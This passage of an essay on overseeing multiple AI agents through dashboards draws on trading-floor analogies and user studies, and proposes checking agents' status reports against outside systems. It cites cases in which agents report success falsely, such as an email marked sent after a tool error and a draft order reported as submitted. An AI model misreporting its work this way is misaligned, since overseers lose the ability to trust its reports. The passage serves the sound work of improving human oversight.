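Xu and colleagues also found that briefly mentioning an event often isn't enough. When a report mentioned an event without the details a reader needed, adding another mention made no measurable difference, but adding evidence from the record raised the score by 19 points. Some of that evidence shared words with the correct answers, which may have made the questions easier.

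Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues studied how people use summaries. In their second study, 12 participants judged whether an agent had answered a question correctly, using one of three formats. The formats were a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to screenshots, and a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants recognized wrong answers 39 percent of the time with the flowchart, 52 percent with the linked text, and 65 percent with the list. The questions differed between formats, so the comparison is rough, but participants' explanations are consistent with it. Several said they accepted a wrong answer because the steps looked reasonable.

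The researchers then built a display around the list of requirements and linked each one to the evidence. In a third study, again with 12 people, they compared it with a version of the ordinary Magentic-UI screen. Correct judgments rose from 35 to 37 out of 48. People who spotted a wrong answer took 230 seconds on average, down from 271. But people who accepted a wrong answer were more confident with the new display, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6.

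One likely reason is the green check mark beside each requirement. The researchers added the marks by hand based on the agent's own account, so the display showed a check even when the agent wrongly recorded a requirement as met. This was a fair imitation of an automatic version, but it put the agent's mistake where people looked first. With so few participants, the size of these effects is very uncertain, but a designer should hesitate before turning an agent's claims into check marks.

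### Does a quiet screen mean that nothing is wrong?

A steady currency price is some evidence to a dealer that the price is right, because many other people are watching it and would trade if they thought it was wrong. But it can still mislead him, as the narrow gap between bid and ask did just before the pound crashed in 2016.

An overseer learns less from a quiet agent dashboard than a dealer does from a quiet screen. The agent may be working normally, stuck, or finished with the wrong job, and usually nobody else is watching it. Many alerts also depend on the agent recognizing that it needs help. Agents sometimes do recognize this. Anthropic found that Claude Code paused to ask questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. But an agent that is confident and wrong has no reason to ask, so it won't trigger these alerts.

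In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested what people do when nothing on the screen signals a fault. They gave 36 people short Python programming tasks and an agent that wrote the code. Sometimes the code was correct, sometimes it failed an automatic check, and sometimes it passed the check but contained a planted mistake. The researchers had told everyone that the check covered only basic functions.

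Participants fixed the hidden mistake in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. In 65 of the 71 cases they did something beyond the required check, such as running the code again or questioning the agent, but much of this could not have revealed the mistake. One program, for example, ignored refunds when it added up a customer's charges. Running the supplied example again might not expose that, but a test with a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

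A visible failure made people more careful, though perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden mistakes that came right after a task with a failed check, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people. If the effect is real, people overseeing an agent that usually succeeds will stop checking its work.

The experiment's tasks were short and the mistakes artificial, and some participants said they would have checked more carefully if the stakes had been higher. Dealers do have high stakes, and they also see a continuous stream of results, which the participants did not. If a dealer misjudges the market, his running profit usually shows it within minutes. The overseer of an agent may not learn of a mistake until a customer complains weeks later.

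### Can the overseer hear colleagues react?

Dealers watched their own prices and listened to the noise of the dealing room, which was useful because it came from people watching other things.

Someone who oversees ten agents may have as many things to follow as a small trading desk, but agents don't react aloud to each other's problems as dealers do. One of the developers interviewed by Long and colleagues felt "like a quarterback across three sessions" and occasionally missed alerts when absorbed in one of them. A person working this way has no colleague at the next desk to point out the blinking card.

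A company could imitate the trading floor by seating people who oversee related agents together, or by giving them a shared channel for reporting anything odd. If one person finds that an agent has been reading dates in the wrong order, the others can check their own agents at once. People who receive the agents' work, such as warehouse staff who get two copies of an order, could use the same channel to complain. They would often notice a mistake before it showed on the dashboard.

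None of the studies above tested this idea, and it has a drawback. Dealers on trading floors picked up one another's excitement along with the facts. In the same way, one alarming message might lead ten overseers to stop a hundred agents that were working properly.

### A market on the screen and work somewhere else

A dealer who sells dollars on an electronic broker makes the trade in the system he is looking at. Knorr Cetina and Bruegger could therefore deny that the screen represented a market somewhere else.

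An agent changes files, bank accounts or machines, and the dashboard shows a description of those changes, which can differ from what actually happened. In a case that Yang and colleagues describe, a user complained that a program could not find certain tables in its database. The agent added some code and reported that the tables would now exist when the program looked for them, but the user restarted the program and got the same errors. The new code discarded every instruction it was supposed to carry out, because each began with a comment. A dashboard could have shown the plan, the edited file and a green status card, all apparently in order, while the tables were still missing.

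The offshore oil and gas industry lies between these two cases. Its staff often work far from the equipment and physical processes they are responsible for, and know them through sensor data that software has processed. Researchers who studied this work over a long period applied Knorr Cetina's idea of the synthetic situation and reached a conclusion close to hers. They argue that the staff work on the patterns the software produces, and that these patterns are more than stand-ins for a physical object. They also argue that nobody can remove all the noise from such data, and that processing it creates something people can work with rather than only losing detail.

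This describes the daily work well. Suppose that software combines readings from several sensors into a warning that a pipe is wearing thin. Nobody has seen the wear, and without the software nobody would be discussing it. But the pipe can still burst while the display looks normal, so the physical object matters more than it does in currency trading. An engineer who forgets this takes a greater risk than a dealer who forgets that the market has no physical location.

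An agent does the work and also supplies much of the account of how it went, which makes its overseer's job harder than that of an offshore engineer reading a pressure sensor. The sensor can be faulty, but it doesn't also operate the valve and report on the operation. However, the overseer can often check the result directly, for example by looking for a file in the archive or asking a bank whether a payment went out. Such checks usually cost far less than sending someone to the seabed.

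### Ten agents on track

Suppose that a company selling kitchen equipment has ten agents at work. At eleven in the morning, the person overseeing them sees this list.

| Agent | Task | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Email 40 customers about a delay | On track |
| 2 | Order spare parts | On track |
| 3 | Put five contracts in the archive | On track |
| 4 | Correct the price calculator | On track |
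| 5 | Pay an approved invoice | On track |
| 6 | Book a meeting room | On track |
| 7 | Update 200 customer addresses | On track |
| 8 | Reserve a van | On track |
| 9 | Compare three insurance offers | On track |
| 10 | Translate a manual | On track |

Ten out of ten looks reassuring, but it is weak evidence. If each agent's report had the same 37 percent chance of containing a false or unsupported claim as the coding reports that Yang and colleagues checked, and the reports were independent, the probability that all ten were free of such claims would be

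0.6276¹⁰ ≈ 0.009,

or about 1 percent. Office tasks may be easier to report on than programming, and many of the false claims would be minor. The calculation still shows why a row of identical statuses should not settle the matter.

Suppose the dashboard also queries the systems where the work was supposed to happen, without going through the agents, and lists any mismatches with the agents' reports at the top.

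| Agent | Evidence from outside the agent | What the overseer can conclude |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The mail server rejected 13 of 40 messages | 13 customers have not heard |
| 2 | The supplier has a draft but no order | Nobody is sending the parts |
| 3 | The archive holds three new files | Two contracts are missing |
| 10 | No change to the manual for 95 minutes | The agent may be stuck |
| 9 | None available | Someone has to read the comparison |
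| 4–8 | Test results, bank, calendar, database and rental firm agree with the agents | Probably fine |

The first three problems are based on examples in *HINTBench* (2026), a collection of agent failures. In one, an agent reported an email as sent after the email tool had returned an error. In another, an agent reported a draft order as submitted. In a third, two of five files failed to upload.

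With the first list, an overseer who had time to check three agents would have to pick them more or less at random. Of the 120 ways to choose three agents from ten, 35 include none of the first three, so she would have a 29 percent chance of missing all three problems and a 1 in 120 chance of finding them all. With the second display, she could check those three agents first.

The outside evidence also has limits. A mail server can confirm that it accepted a message but not that the message made sense. The bank can confirm that it paid the invoice, but the invoice may have been wrong. The price calculator may have passed its tests because nobody thought to test refunds. So the last row includes the word "probably", and the display should let the overseer open each of those five items.

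The dashboard should show "None available" for Agent 9 rather than a green mark, so that the overseer knows she has to do the checking herself. Leaving the status green because no system contradicts it would risk repeating the problem with Citigroup's value box, which showed a plausible number when the real price was missing.

Each outside check also costs money to build, and the company has to update it when the supplier changes its website, so it makes sense to begin with checks on actions that are expensive or hard to reverse. For those actions, a limit the agent cannot override may be more useful than any display, as the missing block at Citigroup's London desk suggests.

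### Which suggestions have evidence behind them?

Researchers have tested some of these design ideas with people or with models. Others are inferences from what happened to dealers.

| Suggestion | Status | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Show each agent's state on one screen and flag those that need input | Tested with 16 people | More tasks completed, no clear gain in control (Long and colleagues) |
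| List requirements and assumptions, with links to the evidence | Tested with 12 people | Wrong answers found faster, accuracy nearly unchanged, more confidence when wrong (Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues) |
| Check reports automatically against the agent's records | Tested on 419 reports | Accurate, but nobody measured whether overseers then decide better (Yang and colleagues) |
| Put evidence in reports as well as mentions | Tested with models as readers | Readers could answer more questions (Xu and colleagues) |
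| Mark where each item comes from and how old it is | Inferred | Dealers treated firm and indicative prices differently |
| Confirm results with the outside system before showing "completed" | Inferred | A dealer's trade takes place in the system he sees, an agent's work does not |
| Show missing evidence as missing | Inferred | Citigroup's value box |
| Set hard limits on the total effect of an agent's actions | Inferred | Citigroup's missing block in London |
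| Let overseers hear about one another's problems | Inferred | Dealers listened to the room |

The suggestion about outside systems seems the most valuable of the inferred ones, and it would be fairly easy to test. Researchers could give two groups the same ten agents, with failures planted in places such as the mail server and the archive. One group would see the status list and the other the outside evidence. They should count the failures each group catches, because participants in two of these studies were often confident when they were wrong.

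Such a test would change both the information and its arrangement. Adding a third group to the test with ten agents could separate the two effects. This group would get all the outside evidence in the order it arrived, without the disagreements at the top. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) made a similar comparison in an experiment where 80 volunteers approved or refused an agent's proposed actions. Two of its four displays contained the same facts, but one listed earlier actions chronologically and the other grouped them by their combined consequences.
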